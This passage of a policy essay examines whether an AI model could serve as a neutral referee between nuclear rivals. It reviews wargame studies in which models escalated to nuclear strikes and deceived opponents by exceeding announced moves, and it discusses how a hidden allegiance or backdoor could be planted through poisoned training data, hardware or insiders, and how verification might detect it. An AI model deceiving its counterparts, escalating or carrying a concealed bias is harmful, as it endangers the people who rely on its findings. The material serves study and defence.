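In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory when it arrived won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
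| Average level of moves, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average level of moves, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Reached level 450 or higher | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached level 1000 | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14, both accidents | 1 of 14 |
| Moves that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached level 450 every time with a deadline, but only once in six attempts without one. In a game over mining rights, it reasoned on the last turn that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won. Its opponents had come to expect restraint, and Gemini twice predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear attack.

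Claude's deception followed a more regular pattern. At low levels it did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust, but between levels 200 and 500 it went further than announced 70% of the time. It threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was unpredictable at every level and described its unpredictability as a tool.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which human raters reward mild answers, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate because most scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. One involved a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, and another a warning that the government would be overthrown.

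The study also included few games. If the deadlines had made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split as uneven as zero wins in four games and six wins in eight would still occur by chance about one time in 16. Its average move rose from 78 to 200, which is stronger evidence of a real change, whether the deadlines or the stakes caused it. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. All three developers have since released newer models, and the version of Claude tested was already nine months old when Payne published.

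### How far the rules caused the escalation

Payne's scoring gives territory to whichever side escalates further, so a model trying to win has a reason to escalate. His instructions also encourage escalation. He tells leaders in the alliance scenario that they will lose their allies if they back down, and leaders in the first-strike scenario that hesitation means annihilation. The critical blog post adds that the accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and could only make a move more aggressive.

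*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with different rules, run by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, setting their own goals and writing out their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

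League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. But within their own game, only the goal changed before the nuclear strikes began, so it is the more likely cause. They propose to test this by running one model on one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goal and the menu separately.

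Other simulations have also produced less extreme results than Payne's. For those described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, required it to weigh escalation against restraint, and ran it hundreds of times on scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it often stayed limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

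Payne anticipated part of this criticism and answers that all three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the framing cannot explain everything. The differences show that the choice of model matters, but not how aggressive any of the models would be under other rules.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) rejects the premise of such studies, arguing that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but told Axios that armed forces already use models to advise human strategists. A referee would also only give advice, so it still matters whether that advice is good.

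### What carries over to a referee

A referee would have no territory to win and no instruction to settle a dispute on one side's terms. If League and Dawson are right, that would remove a major cause of the escalation, and the 95% figure is a poor guide to how a model would handle a shared case file. Some of Payne's other results are closer to a referee's work, because his models also had to judge what their opponents were doing.

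The models were middling forecasters: Claude came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. That margin is wide at the lower end of the escalation ladder, where 50 points separate border incursions from all-out conventional war. Between 6% and 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low, an error that could leave a government unprepared for a nuclear strike.

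The models' handling of accidents is more worrying. Accidents happened in 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The models had no equipment logs to check, so their suspicion was partly reasonable. A referee might have the logs, and could then help a state that had made a mistake convince its rival that it was one. But a model that tends to assume intent might misread the logs too.

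Payne's first-strike scenario also works as a crude test of false alarms, though he did not design it as one. Before either leader has made a move, each receives a report that the other is preparing a massive nuclear attack. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could set off the exchange it was trying to prevent, and it returned its forces to their starting positions. In another game, Gemini launched a full-scale attack on the fourth turn. By Gemini's account, its opponent had issued final warnings for three turns while increasing its use of nuclear weapons, so Gemini had more evidence than the first report.

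Claude did not always act on its doubts. In a game against itself, it wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but threatened the other side's cities in the same turn. This is a serious fault in a leader, but it would matter less in a referee, which only has to report its doubts and leave the decision to others, as long as its stated confidence reflects those doubts.

The blog post also suggests using a third-party AI system that could calm a crisis but never escalate it. Like the algorithm Sankaran proposed, this system would not be neutral.

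### Models as mediators

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, tested how well six models advise people in real conflicts. In June 2025 it gave the models three prompts based on situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers scored every answer out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten criteria, such as whether the model made basic checks before giving advice and whether it warned of the risks.

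| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 37.8 |
| Grok | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT | 24.8 |
| Mistral | 23.3 |
| Claude | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 |

The average score was 27, and IFIT considered every score a failure by minimum professional standards. It mainly criticized the models for giving dangerous advice without the checks that any human mediator would consider essential.

These scores are hard to interpret because IFIT gives none for human mediators and used only three prompts, a small sample. IFIT also set the standard and marked the responses itself. It thinks developers could correct some of the faults by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. The members of a referee would write those instructions themselves, and could require it to ask for missing information before it proposed anything. The low scores may therefore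 reflect the models' default behavior more than their abilities. The models date from mid-2025, and their developers have since replaced most or all of them.

An experiment with ordinary citizens had more encouraging results. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that open discussion can lead people to agreement. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the one likely to have the broadest support. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators somewhat more than half the time, and their views moved closer together.

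The method would be harder to use between states. The participants had little reason to lie about their opinions, but a government could exaggerate its objections to get wording it prefers. Two rival states would also both have to accept the result, while a group of five can settle on a statement that four of them like. Finally, the participants only had to endorse a statement, but a state that agreed to bring half its bombers home would have to do so and trust its rival to do the same.

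A system that searches for wording everyone will accept may produce wording that the two sides understand differently, as Russian and Western strategists do with "deterrence". Such ambiguity can be useful in a joint press statement, but it is dangerous in an agreement about which aircraft must land by a set time.

### Too few crises to learn from

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson point out that this leaves no data on how leaders decide at the top of the escalation ladder, and so nothing to compare a model's choices with.

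The dozen or so well-documented false alarms are too few to establish that a referee is reliable. A referee that was wrong 22% of the time would still judge all 12 correctly about once in 20 attempts, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 independent cases without a mistake, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

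The historical cases are also one-sided, because every known alarm of a nuclear missile attack has been false. A program that always answered "false alarm" would get a perfect score on them but miss a real attack. Researchers can therefore use these cases to test whether a referee would have calmed people down in 1983, but not whether it would recognise a real attack.

Language models have probably been trained on accounts of the famous cases. A model that recognises the Petrov false alarm from the date, the satellite and the five missiles can give the right answer without examining the evidence. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic wargames, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running a model a thousand times would give a precise measure of how it tends to answer, but wouldn't show whether its judgment is sound.

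The shortage is less severe for findings about launches, because engineers can use sensor records from routine tests to simulate thousands of other launches, including attacks. The simulations would be only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of the missiles and sensors, but testers could check them against the next real test.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would give the model a referee's materials, such as sensor tracks, launch notices and equipment logs, and ask it what happened. Some cases should be simulated attacks. Testers should report missed attacks and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure would not show which kind of mistake the model makes.

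They should also score its stated confidence. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gives and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a probability of 90% in ten cases and the event happens in nine, its score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. If it had given 99% each time, its score would have been about 0.098, slightly worse because the one mistake would have added more to the total. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

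GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests also checking whether time pressure and high stakes change a model's findings. Testers could give a model the same file twice, once with an hour to spare and once with a warning that a president must decide in four minutes. They could also compare its answers with and without a sentence saying that one state will lose a war unless it acts. The evidence would be the same each time, so the finding and the stated confidence should be too. A different finding would show that the model was responding to pressure instead of evidence.

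The accidents in Payne's game suggest test cases in which one state really made a mistake and its logs show this. Other cases should contain forged logs, so that a model cannot do well by accepting every excuse. Testers could also remove an important record to see whether the model requests it. They could rewrite a famous false alarm so that the attack is real and ground radars confirm what the satellite detected. A model that still answered "false alarm" would be repeating the outcome of the historical case instead of using the evidence it was given.

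These scores would mean little without something to compare them with. Experts from both states should work through the same files in the same time, and so should a simple program that only matches launches to notices. If the simple program does as well as the language model, the members should use it, because they could check it far more easily.

Proposals for stepping back from a crisis need a different test, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Former officials from the rival states could act out a crisis, with the AI referee drafting proposals in some rounds and human mediators in others. Organisers could count how often both sides accept a proposal and then carry it out. They could also ask each side separately what it thinks it has agreed to, which would expose wording that only seems to settle the dispute.

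The results would apply only to the version of the model that the members tested. League and Dawson want researchers to keep models from changing during a study, for example by storing them locally, and accept that this may prevent them from using the newest ones. The members of a referee would face the same choice between keeping a thoroughly tested version while newer models surpass it and switching to a better one and starting the tests again.

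## Verifying the model and how it was trained

Months of testing are of little use to a government that cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one answering in a crisis. Suppose states A and B have tested a referee model for a year and installed it on a computer in B's territory. When a crisis starts, A needs to know that the computer is still running the agreed model and that nobody built a preference for B into the model during training. Existing tools can mostly confirm that the agreed model is running if A's inspectors can get to the computer, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that no such preference was built in.

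Most research on verifying AI deals with a much larger task than checking a referee. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how states could check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months and find data centres that a rival has hidden. A referee might run on a few dozen chips at sites that every member knows. The members could design it for inspection from the start and afford checks that would be far too expensive for a whole industry.

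### Fingerprints and signed reports

The members would first take a fingerprint of the model. The hash function that protects a stream of sensor data also works on a file of weights, reducing hundreds of gigabytes to a string of typically 64 characters. When the tests end, each government computes the string on its own computer and keeps it. The fingerprint should also cover the software, the standing instructions and the settings, because the same weights can give different findings under different instructions.

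A fingerprint identifies a file, but A still has to know that the computer in B's territory has loaded that file. Attestation is meant to show this. It is a signed report from the hardware stating which software and model it is running, and it works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, a feature called secure boot lets the chip load only approved system software.
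3. The system computes fingerprints of the code and the weights as they load.
4. A sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprints. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its own. The fresh number prevents B from passing off an old report as a new one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered this problem mostly solved in principle. They estimated that a working method for confirming that the same model was trained, tested and used was one to four years away. Commercial AI chips already offer versions of attestation. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used the underlying technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the company Anthropic.

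The weak point is the private key, since anyone who extracts it can sign a report for any model. In this example, B keeps the computer in its own building. SecurityWeek describes how academic researchers with physical access to a server obtained keys that undermine attestation, including that of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel (2025) replied that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. A signed report from a machine that B alone guards would therefore give A little assurance that B's intelligence services had not forged it.

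Guards and inspectors could make up for much of this weakness. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Officers from both states could watch one locked room around the clock, with seals and cameras on the machines. They would still face the problem arms inspectors have over who handles a device last, but they would never have to leave it with one side alone.

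### Why the same question can get two answers

A could also check the findings themselves by entering the same question into its own copy of the model and comparing the answers. This would catch accidental faults as well as cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, in which the software running its models sometimes failed to pick the most likely words. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

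Verification is difficult because two genuine copies of a model often produce different text. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

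A language model performs billions of such additions for every token. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and even how many other questions the machine is handling. The effect on each score is tiny and usually harmless. But the model chooses its next token by comparing scores, so when two candidates are almost tied, rounding can change which one it picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may then change too. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts.

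Engineers can remove these differences on identical machines. One method makes the software add numbers in the same order however busy the machine is. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted it. Another method repeats the calculation only where there is a near-tie. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that rechecking about 19% of the steps made one model's output fully repeatable, and about 15% was enough for another. In a test of a third method, *CoRun* (2026), each of three models gave the same answers to all 32 questions whether the machine handled the questions one at a time or together, though each answer was at most eight tokens long.

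A's check is simple if the machines are identical, because any difference is a warning. But both states would then have to use the same type of chip, probably one designed by one state's firms. If A insists on American chips and B on Chinese ones, their copies will sometimes differ for innocent reasons, and the states will have to tolerate some differences.

### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues devised a way to tell rounding from a real change. Models normally add random numbers to the scores so that their text varies. If the parties agree on a seed, the starting number from which a computer generates the random ones, both copies add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token.

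A feeds the question and the referee's finished answer into its own copy. At each position it measures how far the referee's token fell short of the one that A's copy would have chosen:

d = z(A's choice) − z(referee's token)

Here z is a token's score in A's copy, including the random number. If the two tokens are the same, d is zero. Suppose A's copy gives "consistent" a score of 14.2 and "compatible" 14.1. If the referee wrote "compatible", d is 0.1, which could easily be due to rounding. If it wrote "hostile", which A's copy scores at 6.0, d is 8.2, which is too large for rounding to explain.

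A then averages d over many tokens. To set the limit, the members first run the agreed model on every approved type of machine, with every member watching, and record the averages. They might choose a limit that the average exceeds only 1% of the time when a machine is running the agreed model. A lower limit would catch smaller changes but also produce more false accusations, which the members need to avoid during a crisis.

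In trials with three models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method reliably detected within 300 tokens that a model's weights had been compressed to four bits each, a common way to save money. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Mixing hardware weakened the check. For one model, the basic method could detect a small change in how much randomness the model used when both sides used the same hardware, but not when the honest runs came from two generations of Nvidia chip. Chips from different makers, which might need a still wider tolerance, could weaken it further, and no Chinese chips were tested. The trials also covered only technical faults and shortcuts, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a model retrained to favour one state.

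A referee's answers would be short, to limit what they reveal, and "match" may be a single token. An average over hundreds of tokens can't verify that one word, so the members could check the verdict separately. If A's copy scores "match" far above "no match", a "no match" from the referee is evidence of tampering or a serious fault. If the two scores are almost equal, rounding could reverse the finding, and the referee should have answered "cannot tell".

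A cannot re-run a question that includes B's flight plan, because A is not allowed to see the plan. A can re-run test questions made from harmless material, but these tests are evidence about the real findings only if B cannot predict which questions A will check. Alternatively, a second sealed machine guarded by A could receive both states' encrypted files and repeat the whole calculation.

Spot checks could also miss a rare substitution. If B swaps the model for a fraction f of the answers and A re-checks k answers at random, the chance that A checks at least one of the swapped answers is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at 1% and k at 300, that is about 95%. But B might cheat only once, during a crisis, so the members should re-run every answer. This would be too expensive for a company with millions of customers, but a referee might answer only a few questions a week. Checking is also three to five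 times faster than answering, by Karvonen and colleagues' estimate, because the second copy can process a finished text all at once.

A mathematical proof that the right model gave the answer would remove the need to trust any machine. Producing such a proof currently takes far too long. One system needed about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

If each state keeps the weights, B could test forged evidence on its own copy until the model classified some as genuine. To prevent this, the members might prefer to keep every copy in a jointly guarded room, even though their checks would then be somewhat less independent.

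### Chips that one side designs

All of these checks depend on hardware, and American companies design the leading AI chips. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip it sold to China. The regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). A government that worries about these chips in ordinary business use would be unlikely to accept them in a machine that advises it during a nuclear alert.

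*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that rivals could all trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about what the AI chip had done. If anybody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys. In a referee system, the processor could sign a statement that the agreed model had received two files and produced one answer, without revealing the files' contents.

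The design would be public. Experts from each state would review it, question any choice that looked odd, take apart a sample of finished chips to check whether they matched it, and monitor the factories. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security and good checking software could take several years to develop. Inspectors still cannot fully examine modern circuits, and Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its published design needs more research.

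The proposal also includes features that China complained about in the H20. A guarantee processor could report roughly where a chip is, and could stop the chip from working if its owner missed a regular software update, perhaps due every three months. These features make sense for enforcing limits on AI development, but they would be dangerous in a referee because whoever signs the updates could shut it down during a crisis. A referee would need another version that Petrie and colleagues describe, which verifies but enforces nothing.

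A referee's small size helps here too, because its members would not have to replace millions of chips. Even a prototype batch might be enough. Until such chips exist, the members could run the model on American and Chinese hardware side by side and accept a finding only when the two agree, so that a fault hidden in one country's chips could not change the finding alone. This would require the wider tolerance, and the referee would more often have nothing to report. On the Chinese side, Huawei has announced or built its own version of the sealed computing that attestation relies on.

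### How one state could build in an allegiance

Even if every check succeeds and the agreed model is running on a trustworthy machine, the model could still contain a hidden allegiance, which is a trained-in tendency, not revealed by ordinary use, to favour one party. A hidden allegiance differs from the national preferences that researchers have measured in today's models, which may be unintended and which swap tests can often expose.

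Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank types of deliberate tampering by how hard they are to detect. They worry least about a general political slant, because standard tests detect it fairly easily. A tendency that only particular inputs trigger is harder to detect and already feasible. Their worst case is a model that pursues one party's interests on its own judgement across many situations. They thought models at the time of writing could not do this but might soon be able to.

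They consider training data the main route for influencing the model. Pre-training uses vast amounts of public text, which anyone, including a government, can add to. Post-training uses far fewer examples, so each one has more influence. For a referee, those examples would include the worked cases that both governments negotiated and the judge model's choices, which could pass on that model's own bias.

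The base model, a pre-trained model that other developers can adapt, is another route. The members would probably start from one, since training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of chips and many months. They would then inherit whatever its developer had done to it, and developers rarely publish their training data. The United States and China would each worry about a base model from the other. A model from a third country might suit both politically, but its data could be just as hard to examine.

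The people who train the model also need supervision. Developers hire contractors to write examples, grade answers and clean data, and some of them will be citizens of one of the rival states. Engineers who can change the training code or the stored weights need even closer supervision. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and logs that nobody can alter. The members could also require one engineer from each state to approve every change.

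Testing a model from the outside cannot by itself rule out a hidden allegiance. Scher and Thiergart also advise against relying on current tests to establish how a model is inclined to behave. The other defences have to start earlier, with the training data.

### Joint custody and repeatable training

Under joint custody, each government holds an identical copy of every document used in training. A fingerprint of the whole collection reveals any later addition or change. Each government could search the collection with its own secret tools and remove whatever it distrusted. It would not have to give reasons, because they would show its rival what those tools can find. This veto would need a limit, or a government could use it to remove every account of its own broken promises.

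Reading a sample of the documents would not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne report that researchers at Anthropic found 250 planted documents were enough to give models of various sizes, up to 13 billion weights, a simple hidden response. In a collection of a billion documents, a random sample of a million would have only about a 22% chance of containing any of the 250, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Software has to examine every document, and the filters for doing so still need much development. A smaller collection would be easier to check but would produce a less capable model. This is another reason to leave as much of the referee's work as possible to ordinary programs that both sides can read.

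To prove that they trained the model on the data in custody, the developers need to log the training so that others can repeat it. A model learns in many small steps, each using one batch of documents. The developers would record the order of the batches, the random seeds, the code and the settings, and save the weights at regular intervals. An inspector would then pick a stretch between two saves, load the first set of weights, run the logged batches through the logged code, and compare the result with the second set. For the last stretch, the result should have the same fingerprint as the referee's model.

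Rounding also affects this check. The fingerprints can match exactly on identical machines with repeatable software, but they almost never will on different machines, so inspectors then have to compare the weights themselves and allow small differences. Restarting each stretch of training from saved weights stops those differences from growing over the whole training run.

Checking only a few stretches of training would again be too likely to miss tampering. If somebody had tampered with one of 1,000 stretches, an inspector who repeated 50 at random would find it 5% of the time. Post-training takes much less computing than pre-training, so the members could repeat all of the post-training, and each state could do this at home. Scher and Thiergart thought that repeating another developer's training would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's secrets, which they called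 a tall order. The members of a referee would own the data and the model together and would have no such secrets from each other.

The members could not verify how a base model was trained if its developer kept no full training log or refused to release it. They would have to choose between a strong model with unverified training and a weaker one they had trained from scratch. The weaker model may be good enough to match launches to notices, but probably not to judge what a rival intends.

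Signed certificates could make the record more convincing. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would certify which code and data produced a model, and report that a limited version already exists as open-source software. They also list unsolved problems, including how to detect data or code designed to fool a partial repeat of the training. Even a perfect repeat reproduces whatever the data contained, so if both governments missed planted documents in their searches, they would train the same disloyal model and agree that its fingerprint was correct.

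### Looking inside, and asking a second model

Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns of numbers inside a model correspond to which ideas. Their methods might show that a referee model was using a submarine's nationality to judge whether a sensor had failed, when nationality should have made no difference. Each government could run such searches in private with its own tools.

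If either side found a problem, it could show the evidence to the other, but finding nothing would prove much less. Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Banerjee and Aarne describe four lines of defence (secure infrastructure, auditing of data, auditing of models, and monitoring in use) and call all of them significantly underdeveloped.

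Another approach is to train several models separately and compare their answers. Suppose that A, B and a third state, C, each train a model on their own data, and all three models judge the same file. If A's model favored A, it could not change the majority finding as long as the other two models agreed. If each model were wrong on 5% of files and the errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on only about 0.7% of files. But the errors would not be fully independent, because the models would learn from much of the same public text. They would share some mistakes, and possibly some planted documents.

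National preferences like those Bladon and Bent measured would also make the models disagree when nobody had cheated. The members would therefore have to measure in peacetime how often their models normally disagree, and on what kinds of case. In a crisis, the referee could report each model's answer alongside the majority's. If the models split, the leaders would learn little, which is disappointing but safer than a false finding that appears to come from both governments.

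Several of these methods could work today, while others are still proposals.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of weights and code | Two files are identical | In ordinary use |
| Attestation by a commercial chip | Which software and model a machine loaded | On sale, but weak against whoever holds the machine |
| Exact re-running on identical machines | The agreed model gave the answer | Available in common software |
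| Re-running with a tolerance | The same, on different machines | Research software, tested on three models |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | What a chip did, without revealing the data | Proposal that needs years of work |
| Signed certificate of training | Which code and data produced a model | Limited open-source version |
| Repeating the training | The logged data produced the weights | Feasible on a small scale with full records; untested between rivals |
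| Inspecting the model's internals | Signs of a hidden allegiance | Research, with no conclusive method |
| Comparing separately trained models | One model's findings stand out | Possible with existing models |

### What arms inspectors can measure

Fujimoto and Benz stress that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. Russian and American instruments, for example, should give the same figures for the mass and enrichment of a uranium sample. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Neutrality has no unit of measurement, and two governments could agree on every number in a swap test but still dispute whether the cases were fair.

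Confirming which model is running would be easier than inspecting warheads, though. A model's fingerprint is exact, while a radiation reading has a margin of error. Warhead inspectors also have to confirm what an object is without learning how it works, whereas the members of a referee can all see its weights. But they have no standard for the property they care about most, which is how the model will judge cases on which nobody has tested it.

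The record of nuclear inspection is partly encouraging. Baker reviewed three kinds of treaty, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces, and nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind had no known major failure, although few states are known to have attempted serious violations. Weaker early systems failed. For decades, international inspectors mainly checked the sites states declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection.

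The closest parallel for a referee is nuclear inspectors' failure to find undeclared sites. A training log is also a declaration, and rerunning the training it describes confirms only what the developers chose to write down. Nuclear inspectors dealt with this by also using tips from national intelligence agencies and visiting suspect places. Baker and colleagues recommend drawing on similar human sources for AI, including by protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. A contractor who saw somebody alter the data might reveal more than any scan of the weights. These methods need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people knew about the tampering and how loyal they were.

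A state that breaks a limit on missiles usually needs months to gain much from it, which gives inspectors a chance to detect the violation. But a referee that secretly favored one side could do its damage with one false finding, and an investigation the following week would come too late.

According to Baker, all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow accepted visits to intermediate-range missile sites before opening their long-range ones. A referee's role could grow in the same way. It might start by matching routine test launches to notices, when a mistake would do little harm, and take on harder questions as the checks improved.

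### Research that rivals could share

A government will trust these checks more readily if its own experts helped to develop them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research and finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

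Rivals have also shared safety technology without a treaty. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Each country gained if the other's weapons were harder to misuse, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A public design for a guarantee processor, or a standard procedure for re-running a model's answers, would have some of the same advantages.

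Bucknall and colleagues also describe the risks. Safety research can make AI systems more capable, and it may help one side more than the other. Joint work can expose secrets. A partner could also plant a backdoor in jointly developed equipment or software, which is the problem the research was supposed to solve.

Some projects carry more of this risk than others. Research on making a model's answers repeatable is fairly safe, since companies already publish such work for commercial reasons and it reveals nothing about weapons. Research on tamper-resistant chips is riskier, because testing an enclosure means looking for ways to defeat it, and American export controls already restrict what chip technology can go to China. Research on detecting hidden allegiances in a model is the hardest to share, because it also teaches a team something about how to hide them, and neither government would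 want its rival to know which ones its best tools can't detect.

The two sides could jointly write the test procedures, the format of the training log and the rules for comparing results, and try them out on a small public model unrelated to nuclear weapons. Each would keep its own search tools at home. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to photograph one another's territory from the air, is a useful precedent. The country being photographed could inspect the visitors' aircraft and its agreed sensors before the flight, or insist on supplying its own aircraft.

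## Keeping the system working under cyberattack

A referee that passes every check in peacetime could still fail in a crisis if somebody attacks it. Its own members know its design, guard its machines and may want it to fail. Outsiders could attack it too, including criminals who don't know what they have broken into. Many security experts advise organisations to "assume breach", which means designing systems as if an intruder were already inside. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, think this advice probably applies even to nuclear command systems. They point to Stuxnet, malicious software that reached an Iranian centrifuge in 2010 even though the system had no outside connection.

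### What an attacker could want

An attacker could try to make the system report a false finding, stop it from reporting at the decisive moment, steal secrets, or cast doubt on a true finding. Each of these attacks could come through the data that members submit, the machines that run the model, the network between them, or the displays in each capital.

| Aim | Inputs | Host | Network | Display |
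|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | Forged or misleading data | Altered model or instructions | Altered answer, signed with a stolen key | Screen that shows a different answer |
| Silence | Missing file | Machine switched off | Cut or jammed link | Dead screen |
| Stolen secrets | Copy taken before encryption | Files read while the model uses them | Record of who asks, and when | Answers collected over the years |
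| Doubt | Claim that somebody poisoned the data | Minor intrusion, left for inspectors to find | Visible disruption | Forged finding that contradicts the real one |

A state planning a surprise attack would want its victim to read "no launch". The most direct way to do this is to feed the referee false data, which it would process correctly into a false finding. Signatures on sensor data stop outsiders from forging it, but not the member that holds the key. An attacker could also tamper with the display, which is easier to overlook. In June 1980, a faulty chip sat between correct data and the officers' screens, and NORAD couldn't see what the chip was sending. Each government's terminal should therefore send back a copy of what it displayed, so that the referee can compare it with the finding it sent.

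Stopping the system from answering is easier than falsifying its answers, since an attacker can cut a cable without understanding the model. An answer that arrives ten minutes late is as bad as none when a president has less time than that to decide. A member can also prevent an answer by withholding its own file, or by using up the agreed limit on questions before the crisis starts.

An attacker stealing information would want the referee to keep working and the theft to go unnoticed. Encryption doesn't hide the timing or volume of messages, so if state A sends a burst of them at three in the morning, state B can infer that A's sensors have picked something up. The members could hide these bursts by exchanging messages of equal size at fixed intervals, most of them empty.

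Doubt is probably the easiest thing for an attacker to create, since it may not require breaking into anything. If a true finding embarrasses B, B can claim that somebody tampered with the data. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise in which policy and AI specialists advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The players repeatedly asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data, and they trusted human sources more than machines. They also suggested that leaders might mistrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. This was a single exercise about national systems, and a shared system would probably face more suspicion.

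Some players suggested going back to the last data they trusted, though they weren't sure this was technically possible. A referee could make this easier by keeping a signed log of every file's fingerprint, so that investigators could trace a problem to one file or machine. The log would help the next day, but not during the first minutes of an alert.

### How 2026 changed the threat

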